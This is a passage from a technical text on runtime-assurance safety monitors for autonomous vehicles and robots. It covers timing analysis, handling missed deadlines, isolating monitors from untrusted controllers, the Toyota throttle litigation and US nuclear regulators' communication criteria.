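The worst-case execution time assumes that the program runs without interruption. If several programs share a processor, the monitor may have to wait while more urgent ones run. Response-time analysis calculates the longest time from the moment a program is ready to run until it finishes. Under fixed priorities, the time Rᵢ for program i satisfies

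Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where the sum covers all programs j with a higher priority. C is a program's worst-case execution time, T is the shortest time between its starts, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Rᵢ appears on both sides because a longer wait gives the other programs more chances to interrupt, so engineers solve the equation by repeated substitution.

Suppose the monitor needs 5 ms every 50 ms, and a higher-priority program that reads the sensors needs 2 ms every 6 ms.

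1. Start with the monitor's own 5 ms.
2. The sensor program can start once in 5 ms, so R becomes 5 + 2 = 7 ms.
3. It can start twice in 7 ms, so R becomes 5 + 4 = 9 ms.
4. It can still start only twice in 9 ms, so R stays at 9 ms.

The monitor barely meets its 10 ms limit, even though the processor is busy only 43% of the time. If a later version of the monitor needed 7 ms, R would be 11 ms and the monitor could be late. The same happens if a lower-priority program can hold up the original monitor for 2 ms, for example by locking data that both use. The basic equation leaves out such blocking, so designers have to add it.

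Waiting between programs can add even more delay. Suppose state estimation, the monitor and the switch each run every 50 ms on unaligned schedules. A result can then wait almost 50 ms at each step before the next program picks it up. This can lengthen the response time by up to 150 ms, which raises the trigger distance from 13.3 m to 15.9 m. Designers can avoid these waits by running the three programs in a fixed order within one cycle.

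### Algorithms whose running time varies

A comparison such as d ≥ v²/(2b) takes nearly the same time on every run. Monitors that simulate a recovery or solve an optimisation problem may need more steps in some states than in others. Jäger and colleagues note that the running time of control barrier function filters is especially hard to bound if the command affects the motion nonlinearly, because the optimisation problem may then have many local solutions. They also report that the more precise methods for computing reachable states are too slow to run during operation, so engineers usually run them in advance.

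One remedy is to ensure that the monitor has a usable answer however early it has to stop. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a loop that does this. The program first uses large time steps to compute a set containing every state the system could reach within a short period. If time remains, it halves the step and starts again. Even a rough result includes every reachable state, so it can cause needless braking but cannot cause the monitor to miss a possible collision.

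For example, when a vehicle brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s², a program that assumes the vehicle keeps the speed it had at the start of each step until the step ends will always overestimate the stopping distance.

| Time step (s) | Calculated stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.125 | 10.625 |
| Exact result | 10 |

Each halving doubles the work and halves the error. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm. *Anytime Ellipsoidal Over-approximation of Forward Reach Sets of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) does the same with ellipsoids instead of boxes. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) brought real-time reachability to the Simplex architecture. According to *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023), one implementation for small embedded processors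 avoids recursion and data structures that grow during operation, both of which make running times harder to predict.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor switches to the safety controller if the area the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the area an opposing car could reach. It assumes that the opponent keeps its speed and direction for the short period considered, so the guarantee does not cover an opponent that suddenly brakes or swerves.

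An anytime algorithm must finish its first rough pass before the deadline. Its final answer depends on how much time it had, so two runs with identical readings may produce different verdicts. Both verdicts are conservative, but a passed test is less informative because the result may not be repeatable.

Designers can restore a bound on running time by fixing the number of iterations. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents an algorithm in which a single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of iterations, which allows static limits on its running time. The smallest proven limit on an Infineon microcontroller was 32.861 ms. In the vehicle example, this would exceed the monitor's 10 ms by about 23 ms and increase the trigger distance by 0.4 m, which many designers would accept to get a proven bound.

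*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, limits the computation in another way, by checking only a few moments in the predicted motion. The monitor keeps two drones apart and runs on a small computer on board each one. It predicts one second ahead but checks only nine moments, most of them close to the one that mattered most in the previous cycle. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the command, and sends the backup command if none satisfies the constraints. A complete decision most often took 2.5 to 3 ms, within a cycle of 10 ms. The method must check every corner of a box that has one dimension for each state variable, so each added variable doubles the number of corners. The two drones have eight variables, which give 256 corners, and twelve variables would give 4,096.

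Designers can also do the slow work before deployment. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) converts a safety margin in metres into a guaranteed minimum time before that margin runs out. Suppose a new control law takes 20 ms to compute, but the current one is certified for only another 19 ms. A monitor that checks only whether the current law is safe at this moment would keep using it, and the replacement would arrive too late.

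In Malik's example, a car follows another one. If h is the distance to spare in metres, the guaranteed time in seconds is

Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8.

The constants come from a closing speed of at most 4 m/s at the edge of the safe set and a relative acceleration of at most 8 m/s². With 1 m to spare, Φ is 0.21 s. The monitor requests a new control law when Φ falls to the longest time needed to produce it plus two sampling intervals, and it switches to the fallback when only one interval remains. In simulation, triggers based on distance alone acted too late in every setting tested, while this rule kept the car safe. Simulating the motion in each cycle was equally safe but took 60 times as long. Malik's proof assumes that the fallback takes effect instantly, so the designer has to include the brake delay in the safety margin.

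Few of the published computing times are upper limits.

| Monitor | Processor | Time per decision (ms) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed time limit (Malik) | Simulated microcontroller | 0.002 | Median |
| Motion simulated in each cycle (Malik) | Simulated microcontroller | 0.121 | Median |
| Precomputed recoverable sets (Jäger and colleagues) | Desktop-class processor on a robot | 0.028, at worst 4.13 | Measured average and maximum |
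| Reachable set and optimisation (Llanes and colleagues) | Small computer on a drone | 2.5 to 3.0 | Most frequent measured range |
| Reachability with capped iterations (*WCET-aware reachability*) | Microcontroller | 32.861 | Proven upper limit |

The systems differ too much for a ranking, but the slowest figure is the only one that could go straight into a safety calculation.

Computing time may also be a small part of the warning time a monitor needs. Jäger and colleagues varied how far ahead their robot's monitor looked. In a simulation that matched the monitor's model exactly, looking one 50 ms cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of its path. With the same lookahead, the real robot strayed by up to 11.44 m. Looking ten cycles ahead still led to a few violations, with a maximum deviation of 1.11 m, and only fifteen cycles, or 0.75 s, kept the robot within the limit in every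 test. The monitor needed a warning time thousands of times longer than its average computing time because its model left out much of how the robot moves.

### Delivering the command over a network

If the monitor and the equipment it protects are on different computers, the command also has to travel between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, measured this on a 5G mobile network with simulated radio links. Two automatic agents controlled the radio capacity. One reserved more of it for delay-sensitive traffic and the other reduced the total to save energy, so they kept conflicting. An arbiter checked each proposed change and rejected those that would reserve more capacity than was available, were too small to matter, or affected a setting changed in the previous 8 seconds.

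Delivering an approved change to the base station took a median of 264.7 ms, with a range of 216.6 to 338.9 ms over 750 measurements. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the arbiter's own computing time as negligible by comparison. The system delivered each change by writing a file that the base station reloaded periodically, so a commercial network could be faster or slower. Adding a 265 ms delivery delay to the vehicle's 200 ms response time would raise the trigger distance from 13.3 m to 18 m, however fast the monitor was.

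The 8-second rule reflects a different timing requirement, that an agent should not act again until its last change shows up in the measurements. Otherwise it tends to overshoot. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimated the delay from observation to visible effect at about 7 seconds, mostly because the agents acted only every 5 seconds, and set the waiting time just above it. With the arbiter, swings in total capacity fell from 8.4 to 0.4 of the network's 51 resource blocks. However, delay-sensitive traffic did not benefit, and it missed its target slightly more often than with no agents at all. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of automated network control, lists assurance that takes latency into account among the open problems.

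### When the monitor misses its deadline

If the monitor has no verdict after 10 ms and the switch keeps passing the untrusted controller's commands until the verdict arrives, those commands reach the vehicle unchecked. The trigger distance covers a delay of only 200 ms. If the monitor skips one 50 ms cycle just as the vehicle reaches the 13.3 m threshold, the brakes act after 250 ms and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.9 m/s.

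The switch therefore has to treat a missing verdict as a rejection. A stuck program cannot report that it is late, so a separate timer, usually in hardware, should trigger the change. The recovery command must be ready by the deadline, because computing it afterward would add to the delay. Black-Box Simplex meets this requirement by storing a command sequence, and Abdi's restart-based design meets it by writing the recovery command to the actuators first.

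A verdict can also arrive on time but be based on an old reading, for example because the sensor has stopped sending new ones. The monitor should check when each reading was taken and reject any older than the delay calculation allows.

Strict deadlines increase the number of false alarms. If the monitor were late 2.6 times an hour, the vehicle would brake needlessly that often. Designers can instead allow for one missed cycle in the response time. In the example, this raises the trigger distance to 14.15 m, and lateness then causes braking only after two missed cycles in a row. This helps little if the cause of the delay lasts several cycles.

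Monitors for general-purpose robots often lack such deadlines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, and that local protection keep working when remote services fail. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose neural networks turn images and instructions into movements, warns that taking time to diagnose a problem may itself lead to a collision.

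*RESCUE* (2026) tested how often robot monitors raise the alarm in time. Each monitor raised it after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the runs where both the alarm time and that moment could be determined. Many runs became unrecoverable very early, so the late alarms do not prove that the monitors were slow. The result also depends on how much time the robot is given to recover. Giving it a fresh time allowance instead of the original deadline changed the classification of 29 of 55 runs.

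## Keeping the untrusted software from stopping or slowing the monitor

The 10 ms limit on the monitor's decision holds only while the monitor gets the processor time and memory access its designers assumed. An untrusted controller on the same computer can take these away without proposing an unsafe command. This can happen by accident, for example when the controller loops forever or loads a large neural network.

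### How one program harms another

NC State University's lecture slides *Dependable Systems* (2025) list ways faulty code on a small controller can stop other tasks. The code might disable all interrupts, loop forever in a high-priority routine, keep a resource that another task needs, or crash the operating system. On larger chips, programs also compete for caches and memory. The table lists the main ways this interference can happen.

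| Path | What can happen | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Memory writes | A stray write changes the monitor's code, limits or stored state | Memory protection hardware, which confines each program to its own addresses |
| Operating-system crash | Every program that depends on the operating system stops | A small verified kernel, or a separate computer |
| Processor time | A program runs too long, so the monitor starts late | A time budget that the kernel enforces, or a separate core |
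| Locks and messages | A program holds something the monitor waits for, or floods its input | No shared locks, and a limit on the message rate |
| Caches and memory bandwidth | The monitor runs on time, but each memory access takes longer | Divided caches, bandwidth limits, or separate memory |
| Devices that write memory directly | A network card or graphics processor overwrites the monitor's data, bypassing the processor's own protection | An input-output memory management unit, which checks the addresses that devices use |
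| Power, clock and heat | A voltage drop resets the chip, or the chip slows down because it is hot | Separate supply, clock and cooling |

Contention for memory slows the monitor but does not stop it. If the switch rejects late verdicts, the delay causes needless braking rather than a crash, provided that the untrusted software cannot also delay the timer, the switch or the recovery controller.

Designers can separate the trusted and untrusted software to different degrees. Each row below adds to the protection of the row above it.

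| Separation | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Stray writes by other programs | Kernel faults and most delays | Very little |
| Partition under a verified kernel or hypervisor | Crashes of the untrusted operating system, and overruns on the same core | Contention between cores, hardware faults | Work to verify and configure the kernel, and some idle processor time |
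| Own core | Competition for processor time | Shared caches, memory, clock and power | A core that the untrusted software cannot use |
| Own chip | Contention for memory, and faults that reset or reconfigure the other chip | A shared power supply, shared sensors | Space, weight, wiring and connectors |
| Own power supply | Loss of the other chip's supply | Shared sensors, and the same mistake in both specifications | More weight, and another supply that can fail |

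### Time budgets and containers

An ordinary operating system gives each process its own memory but does not guarantee it processor time. When a task runs longer than planned, it delays other tasks and issues its own command late. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, treats these as two separate problems.

A time budget solves the first problem, because the operating system pauses any task that has used up its budget. For the second, a small verified routine runs just before the deadline and sends a safe default command. If the task may run for C milliseconds and the routine needs E, the designer reserves B = C + E in each cycle.

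The team tested this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. The program that checked each command used a general-purpose logic solver, and the team never obtained a guaranteed limit on its running time. When a check took too long, the routine commanded the drone to hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. Faster checks meant the routine intervened less often, but the guarantee still depended on it.

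A time budget doesn't limit memory traffic. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a test on a drone that used a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with four cores. The untrusted autopilot ran in a container, which gives a program its own view of the system but shares the operating-system kernel. The container had one core to itself, and the monitor and safety controller ran outside it.

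| Event in flight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A program in the container used up memory bandwidth, with no limit in place | The drone drifted and crashed |
| The same, with a limit on each core's memory traffic | The drone wobbled briefly, then steadied itself |
| A program flooded the monitor's side with messages | The drone circled more and more widely until the monitor cut the connection and switched to the safety controller |
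| The untrusted autopilot stopped | The monitor noticed the silence and switched |

The crash happened even though the attacking program could not use the safety controller's cores. The container added almost no processor load: the cores were idle 95 to 99% of the time with it running, compared with 77 to 86% with a virtual machine. But that virtual machine emulated a different processor in software, so the comparison overstates the overhead of a modern hypervisor.

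Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot escape the container and the host operating system is sound. They recommend a verified operating system but used ordinary Linux, because no available autopilot hardware worked with a verified one.

### Partitions and the HACMS trials

ARINC 653, an aviation standard for operating systems, divides memory and processor time between partitions. Each partition runs only in fixed windows of a repeating schedule. If the monitor has a 10 ms window in every 50 ms, a runaway program in another partition cannot use any of it. But a reading that just misses the window has to wait for the next one, and this wait counts toward the monitor's response time.

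The partitions are only as reliable as the kernel that enforces them. The seL4 kernel is small enough that its developers were able to prove, with a computer checking each step, that its code matches its specification. The untrusted software can run on Linux inside one partition, and if that copy of Linux crashes, the other partitions are not affected.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to DARPA, a team of testers could take over the systems remotely when the project began.

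The engineers then moved the helicopter's mission computer to seL4. This computer communicates with the ground station and directs a separate flight-control computer. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes two partitions on it, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on Linux. The testers installed their code in the camera partition. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports a successful flight in July 2015 with seL4 on the mission computer.

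At the end of the programme, the testers attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

This is strong evidence that a partition can contain hostile software on a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence that a partition can protect a monitor that shares a chip with a neural network, because the flight-control software already had its own computer. The trials also tested security rather than timing, and the seL4 proofs of that period covered neither execution time nor a kernel running on several cores. The technology has since moved towards products, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

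In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the monitor and a neural controller on one chip. A hypervisor, a small layer of software that runs several operating systems side by side, gave Linux and the neural network three virtual processors and 2 GB of memory. The monitor and safety controller had one processor, 256 MB and a real-time operating system. Only this trusted side could access the sensors and the motor.

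The system had to balance a pendulum, with a control cycle of 4 ms and a check every 2 ms. In 10,000 samples, the monitor's main calculation never took more than 0.4 microseconds, and its switching logic never took more than 3.2 microseconds. Sending the state to the neural network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest reply barely met the 4 ms deadline. The monitor also checks that fresh commands keep arriving, and it can switch to the safety controller if they stop. The neural network's timing therefore affects how often the safety controller takes over, but the safety argument does not depend on that timing.

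### Separate cores still share memory

Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, points out that ARINC 653 scheduling isolates programs on a single core but not programs on different cores, which still compete for caches, interconnects and main memory.

Engineers measure the effect by running a program alone and then again while stress programs run on the other cores. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) defines the slowdown as

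Δ = T_interference / T_isolation.

The slowdown can be very large because requests to different rows of the same memory bank have to wait for one another, whereas a chip's many banks can serve requests in parallel. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a guaranteed bandwidth, the rate that remains if every request goes to a different row of one bank. Each request carries 64 bytes and takes one row-cycle time, t, so the guaranteed bandwidth is 64/t, or about 1.07 GB/s when t is 60 nanoseconds. The paper's measurements came close to the calculated values.

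| Computer | Advertised peak (GB/s) | Measured guaranteed bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 12.8 | 0.94 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 17.1 | 0.95 |
| Intel desktop | 34.1 | 1.32 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin AGX, a computer for robots | 204.8 | 1.04 |

The Orin's peak bandwidth is 16 times that of the Raspberry Pi 4, but its guaranteed bandwidth is only about 10% higher, so buying a faster computer does little to improve the worst case.

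On the Raspberry Pi 5, programs on three other cores made a test program run 88 times slower while writing less than 0.44 GB/s in total. The stress programs that used the most bandwidth caused the least slowdown, so a safeguard that measures only total memory traffic could miss the worst case.

If a 10 ms monitor slowed down by the same factor, it would need 880 ms. Allowing for this would raise the vehicle's trigger distance at 10 m/s from 13.3 m to about 30 m. But the test program did little except read from main memory, and a simple monitor would slow down much less. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, found almost no interference from other cores when a program's data fit in its own core's private cache. A braking formula easily fits, but a large lookup table or a simulation of many obstacles may not, which is another practical reason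 to keep the monitor small.

Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether dividing the shared cache protects larger programs. On a Rockchip RK3568, a chip for embedded computers, they ran an object-tracking program beside a stress program. When the stress program read from memory, an equal split of the cache cut the worst slowdown from a factor of 1.28 to 1.08. When it wrote to memory, the same split raised the slowdown slightly, from 1.59 to 1.63. With a quarter of the cache, the tracking program's slowdown reached 2.8. The programs still share the memory behind the cache, and a program with less cache uses that memory more often.

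Limits on memory traffic work better. In *A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* (2026), execution times varied by up to 138.9% when three stress programs ran at the same time, and by up to 20.7% when a regulator gave each core a quarter of the bandwidth. Sullivan and colleagues simulated a chip on which programs slowed by a factor of about 6.2 in the worst case. Limiting the three other cores to 53 MB/s reduced that factor to 1.1, but left those cores with very little bandwidth. Applying the same limit to each memory bank separately gave nearly the same protection, and ordinary programs on the other cores ran 5.74 times faster on average. Existing processors do not contain the circuit this requires, which added less than 0.5% to the chip's area and reduced its maximum clock speed by 3%.

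Graphics processors can also slow the monitor, because they often run the untrusted neural network and share memory with the main cores. *Ripple* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's GB10 chip, a program on the main cores read about 150 GB/s while the graphics processor worked within its own cache, but only about 85 GB/s once the graphics processor also used main memory. The program's cache misses hardly changed, so dividing the cache would not have helped.

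All these figures are measured worst cases, and a different mix of programs could do more harm. A core also cannot protect itself from changes to the whole chip. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, warn that a fault on a core with the highest privileges can alter the power and clock settings for every core.

### What aviation regulators ask of multicore processors

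EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) explains how an applicant can show the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that a multi-core processor is acceptable in an aircraft. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is the American counterpart. Each describes one acceptable method, and an applicant may propose another.

The guidance defines an interference channel as any route by which software on one core can affect software on another. The applicant has to do the following, with fewer requirements for less critical software.

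1. Describe the processor, its active cores and the software on each.
2. Record the processor's settings, and protect the critical ones against accidental changes.
3. Identify the interference channels, and verify the measures against them.
4. Show that the software's total demand for shared resources does not exceed the supply.
5. Show that every program works correctly and has time to finish when all the others are running.
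6. Check the flow of data and control between programs on different cores.
7. Detect and handle failures inside the processor, if necessary with a "safety net" outside it.

An applicant who demonstrates robust partitioning may test the programs and measure their execution times separately. Robust time partitioning means that no partition exceeds its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. The Raspberry Pi 5 would not meet this requirement for a memory-intensive monitor unless something limited the other cores.

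The third requirement is especially hard to meet because manufacturers do not publish everything about their chips, and an applicant cannot verify a measure against a channel nobody has found. Sullivan and colleagues had to work out from timing measurements how each computer assigns addresses to memory banks, and they could only estimate some of the Orin's memory parameters.

### A separate chip, or a restart

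System-Level Simplex avoids most of these channels by moving the monitor and the safety controller to dedicated hardware. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) applied it to an inverted pendulum and a heart pacemaker. The trusted parts ran on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, while the complex controller ran on an ordinary processor. The pendulum design withstood the faults injected into the controller software and the operating system.

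Jagtap and colleagues looked for similar protection without a second chip. Their design uses a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software resets it in time. The restart reloads all the software from read-only storage. They injected seven faults into this design and compared the results with what the two older architectures can tolerate.

| Fault | Simplex on one operating system | Trusted parts on their own hardware | One board with restarts |
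|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller sends nothing | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Untrusted controller commands maximum voltage | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Untrusted controller's timing degrades | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A task uses too much processor time | Unsafe | Safe | Safe after a restart |
| A task keeps a shared resource | Unsafe | Safe | Safe after a restart |
| Operating system freezes | Unsafe | Safe | Safe after a restart |
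| Computer reboots | Unsafe | Safe | Safe after a restart |

They tested the restarts on a simulated pendulum and a laboratory model of a helicopter. While the computer restarts, the motors keep following the last command. The monitor therefore accepts a command only if the system would stay safe under it for one 50 ms cycle plus a 250 ms restart, and would still be recoverable afterwards. Changes to the start-up software had cut the restart time from several seconds to 250 ms. Adding 250 ms to the braking vehicle's response time would raise its trigger distance from 13.3 m to 17.7 m, and a restart of several seconds would make the design impractical.

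The restarted software also has to catch up on interrupted work. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, three tasks normally meet their deadlines, but after a restart all three have to run again and one misses its deadline. A restart helps only if the computer then works long enough to send at least one new command. Jagtap and colleagues assume that it does, that the hardware is reliable, and that faults can silence the trusted programs but not alter them. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) used restarts against deliberate attacks, and its helicopter model stayed safe and recovered.

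Separate hardware can also detect trouble before the vehicle moves incorrectly. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, used an FPGA to time the untrusted controller's code and detected changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This method requires a controller with very regular timing, so it would be of little use with the neural network on the pendulum, whose response times varied by more than 3,000 microseconds.

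Another possibility is to leave the monitor on the shared processor and have a hardware observer check it. Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, describe an observer that follows the activity on the processor's internal connections. Their safety software must handle up to N incoming messages in each cycle and then run its checks, so it meets its deadline D if

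N × C_message + C_checks ≤ D,

where each C is a worst-case execution time. The observer counts the messages and times each cycle, and it raises an alarm if either exceeds its limit. It can therefore detect a flood of messages even if the flood has overwhelmed the software.

### The Toyota throttle case

One issue in the litigation over Toyota's electronic throttle was whether a fail-safe can share a task with the function it guards. In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma after what its driver, Jean Bookout, described as unintended acceleration. She was injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's code, testified for the plaintiffs at the 2013 trial. NASA engineers had already studied the throttle system for the US road safety regulator and published their findings in 2011.

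| Question | NASA engineers, 2011 | Barr's testimony, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the electronics open the throttle dangerously? | They found no electronic flaw that could cause the large openings behind high-speed incidents, but said this did not prove that none existed | An error in memory could stop one task and leave the throttle open |
| Would the fail-safes catch it? | They described several layers, including checks between two processors | Many of the fail-safes ran in the task that controlled the throttle, so they would stop with it |
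| Did the memory correct errors? | They understood that the main processor's memory did | The 2005 Camry's did not |
| Would the second processor step in? | It could detect faults and cut engine power | It might not act until the driver changed the position of the brake pedal |

Barr thought it more likely than not that a software fault had caused the crash. He could not show a trace of the fault, because this kind of error disappears when the computer loses power. Toyota denied that its electronics were at fault. The jury found against the company and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

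Neither the verdict nor NASA's study establishes what happened in that car. NASA's and Barr's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because NASA's engineers looked for a flaw that would explain the reported incidents, while Barr described what would happen if a particular task stopped, whatever the reason. If Barr was right about the task, the design had a common-cause failure, because anything that stopped the throttle control would also have stopped many of its fail-safes.

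The Camry had a second processor, but according to Barr, it could miss the failure because its check depended on the driver moving the brake pedal. A separate chip therefore helps only if it can detect the failures that matter and respond without assistance.

### One chip or two

Nesti and colleagues argue for one chip because a second computer duplicates hardware, and many robots and drones have strict limits on size, weight and power. A second board also needs cables and connectors, which shake loose and corrode, and a broken connection to the monitor causes a false alarm. Communication within one chip is fast, which shortens the response time.

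The main argument for putting the controller and monitor on separate chips is that a single chip can fail as a whole. In the earlier example of a monitored controller, the missed-hazard rate was 10⁻⁸ per hour plus M1, the contribution from everything the controller and monitor share. If they share a chip that fails dangerously once in ten million hours, M1 is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the other term, and further work on the monitor's code barely reduces the missed-hazard rate.

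How often a chip failure is dangerous depends on the vehicle. A delivery robot can have brakes that engage when power or commands stop, so it stops if its chip dies. Only a failure in which the chip keeps sending plausible but wrong commands would count towards M1, and that is much rarer. There is therefore a good case for using one chip where stopping is safe and the monitor is small enough to avoid most contention. The case is poor where a computer has to keep steering the vehicle, as in a drone, which falls if it loses its only computer.

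A second chip can also do useful work while standing by as a backup. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes two control units that back each other up in this way. With a control cycle of 4 ms, the prototype detected a failed unit and had a fallback running on the other within 5 ms.

Two chips that share a power supply will still both stop if it fails, and two in one sealed box can overheat together. Separate supplies remove only part of this risk if both draw on the same battery. Some FPGAs also share a chip with ordinary processor cores, as in the one Nesti and colleagues used for the pendulum. A monitor in the FPGA section of that chip would not compete with the neural network for processor time, but it could still share heat and power with it. If the monitor and the controller rely on the same sensor, a false reading can cause errors in both.

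## What may pass between the untrusted controller, the monitor and the actuators

Even a monitor on its own chip usually has to receive the untrusted controller's commands, and a fault can reach it through those messages. A message might be so long that it overwrites the monitor's memory, or the monitor might stall while it waits for a reply. The monitor also gives no protection if the controller can bypass it and command the brakes directly. Designers therefore have to specify what each connection may carry.

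### The nuclear regulator's criteria

The most explicit published rules are in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), which deals with reactors whose operators use computer screens instead of panels of gauges and switches. Such a reactor has several safety divisions, which are sets of protective equipment that have separate power supplies and can each do the same job. The NRC staff accept two-way communication between a safety division and ordinary equipment if the design meets 20 criteria. The division's safety processor corresponds to the monitor in runtime assurance, and the ordinary equipment corresponds to the untrusted controller.

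| Criterion | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The safety function needs nothing from outside its division, except other divisions' votes | An outside system fails and the safety function stops with it |
| A separate communications processor handles all messages | A communication error crashes or delays the safety program |
| The two processors share only a dedicated memory, and the safety processor has priority | The safety program waits while the other processor uses the memory |
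| The safety processor exchanges no acknowledgements and accepts no outside interrupts | It waits for a reply that never comes, or a flood of messages takes up its time |
| Every message has the same layout and contains every value, changed or not | The program misreads an unexpected message, or its workload jumps when many values change at once |
| Incoming data go to fixed memory locations with no other use | A message overwrites the program or its outputs |
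| No message can supply instructions or make the program jump to another routine | An outside system takes control of the safety program |

Without the ban on acknowledgements, the monitor in the vehicle example could wait up to 100 ms for a reply, which would raise the response time from 0.2 to 0.3 s and the trigger distance at 10 m/s from 13.3 to 15 m. Interrupts can harm timing just as much. If each message caused an interrupt that took 10 microseconds to handle, 50,000 messages a second would use half of the processor's time.

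The protection must also be inside the division it protects. A limit on how many messages the untrusted controller sends does not count if it is in the controller's own software, because that software may be faulty. If the safety processor cannot access the shared memory, it must complete its task on time without the data.

A safety channel should receive only information that supports its safety function. The NRC applies this rule even to useful functions, such as comparing sensor readings between divisions to find a failing sensor. That comparison should be done outside the safety system because it adds complexity and lets one division influence another.

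A drawback of these protections is that the communications processor and the shared memory both count as safety equipment, so they have to meet the same quality requirements as the safety processor.

According to the NRC's web page *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, the agency has since incorporated the 2009 document into Regulatory Guide 1.152. The current version, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), takes most of its criteria from the industry standard IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016. Plant operators do not have to follow the guide.

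The draft that the NRC published for comment in 2023 relies on the standard for independence between divisions but spells out some of the older points, namely that links should have enough capacity to avoid congestion, that direct links should not pass through outside equipment, and that processors should act only on commands that pass error checks. The 2009 document ruled out sending any software instructions to a safety processor in service, whereas the draft rules out only those that could impair the processor. Under both, no outside message should redirect the program. The draft also describes a watchdog timer that is independent of the processor it monitors and can put the outputs into a safe state by itself.

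Deliberate attacks fall under separate NRC rules, but the draft accepts one relevant measure, a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction. In runtime assurance, such a device could carry sensor readings to the untrusted controller, but the controller's proposed command still has to travel the other way.

### Twelve ways a message can go wrong

The 2009 document lists twelve credible communication faults. The table groups them by their usual cause, although some can have several.

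| Usual cause | Faults in the NRC's list | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise or faulty hardware | Corrupted contents; corrupted header or address | A checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message |
| Congestion, buffering or a broken link | Lost, late, repeated or out-of-order messages | A sequence number and a deadline |
| Wrong routing | Messages from an unknown source; messages delivered to the wrong place | A sender code and a dedicated cable |
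| Faulty sender | Messages that are too long or too frequent; values out of range; data in the wrong position | Fixed length, range checks and a separate communications processor |

None of these defences catches a plausible but wrong value. A correct checksum only indicates that the message arrived as the sender wrote it. The research behind the guidance, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported in the NRC's *Design Practices for Communications and Workstations in Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, distinguishes communication failures, in which data are lost in transmission, from information failures, in which the message looks valid but its contents are wrong.

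The harm a fault does depends on which link it affects. If noise alters the untrusted controller's command and the checksum misses it, the monitor still checks the altered command as it would any other. But if noise alters the monitor's verdict, a rejection could become an acceptance, and if the recovery command is lost, the vehicle does not brake. The NRC calls communications that a safety function needs "vital" and recommends error-detecting codes and a dedicated cable for them.

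It also calls for response-time calculations to allow for transmission errors. If the link to the brakes can lose one message and the switch repeats its command every 50 ms, the designer has to add another 50 ms to the response time, just as for a missed monitor cycle.

### A command interface for a learned controller

An interface that meets these criteria is very small. For the vehicle, it could be one eight-byte message, sent every 50 ms, that carries a single acceleration command.

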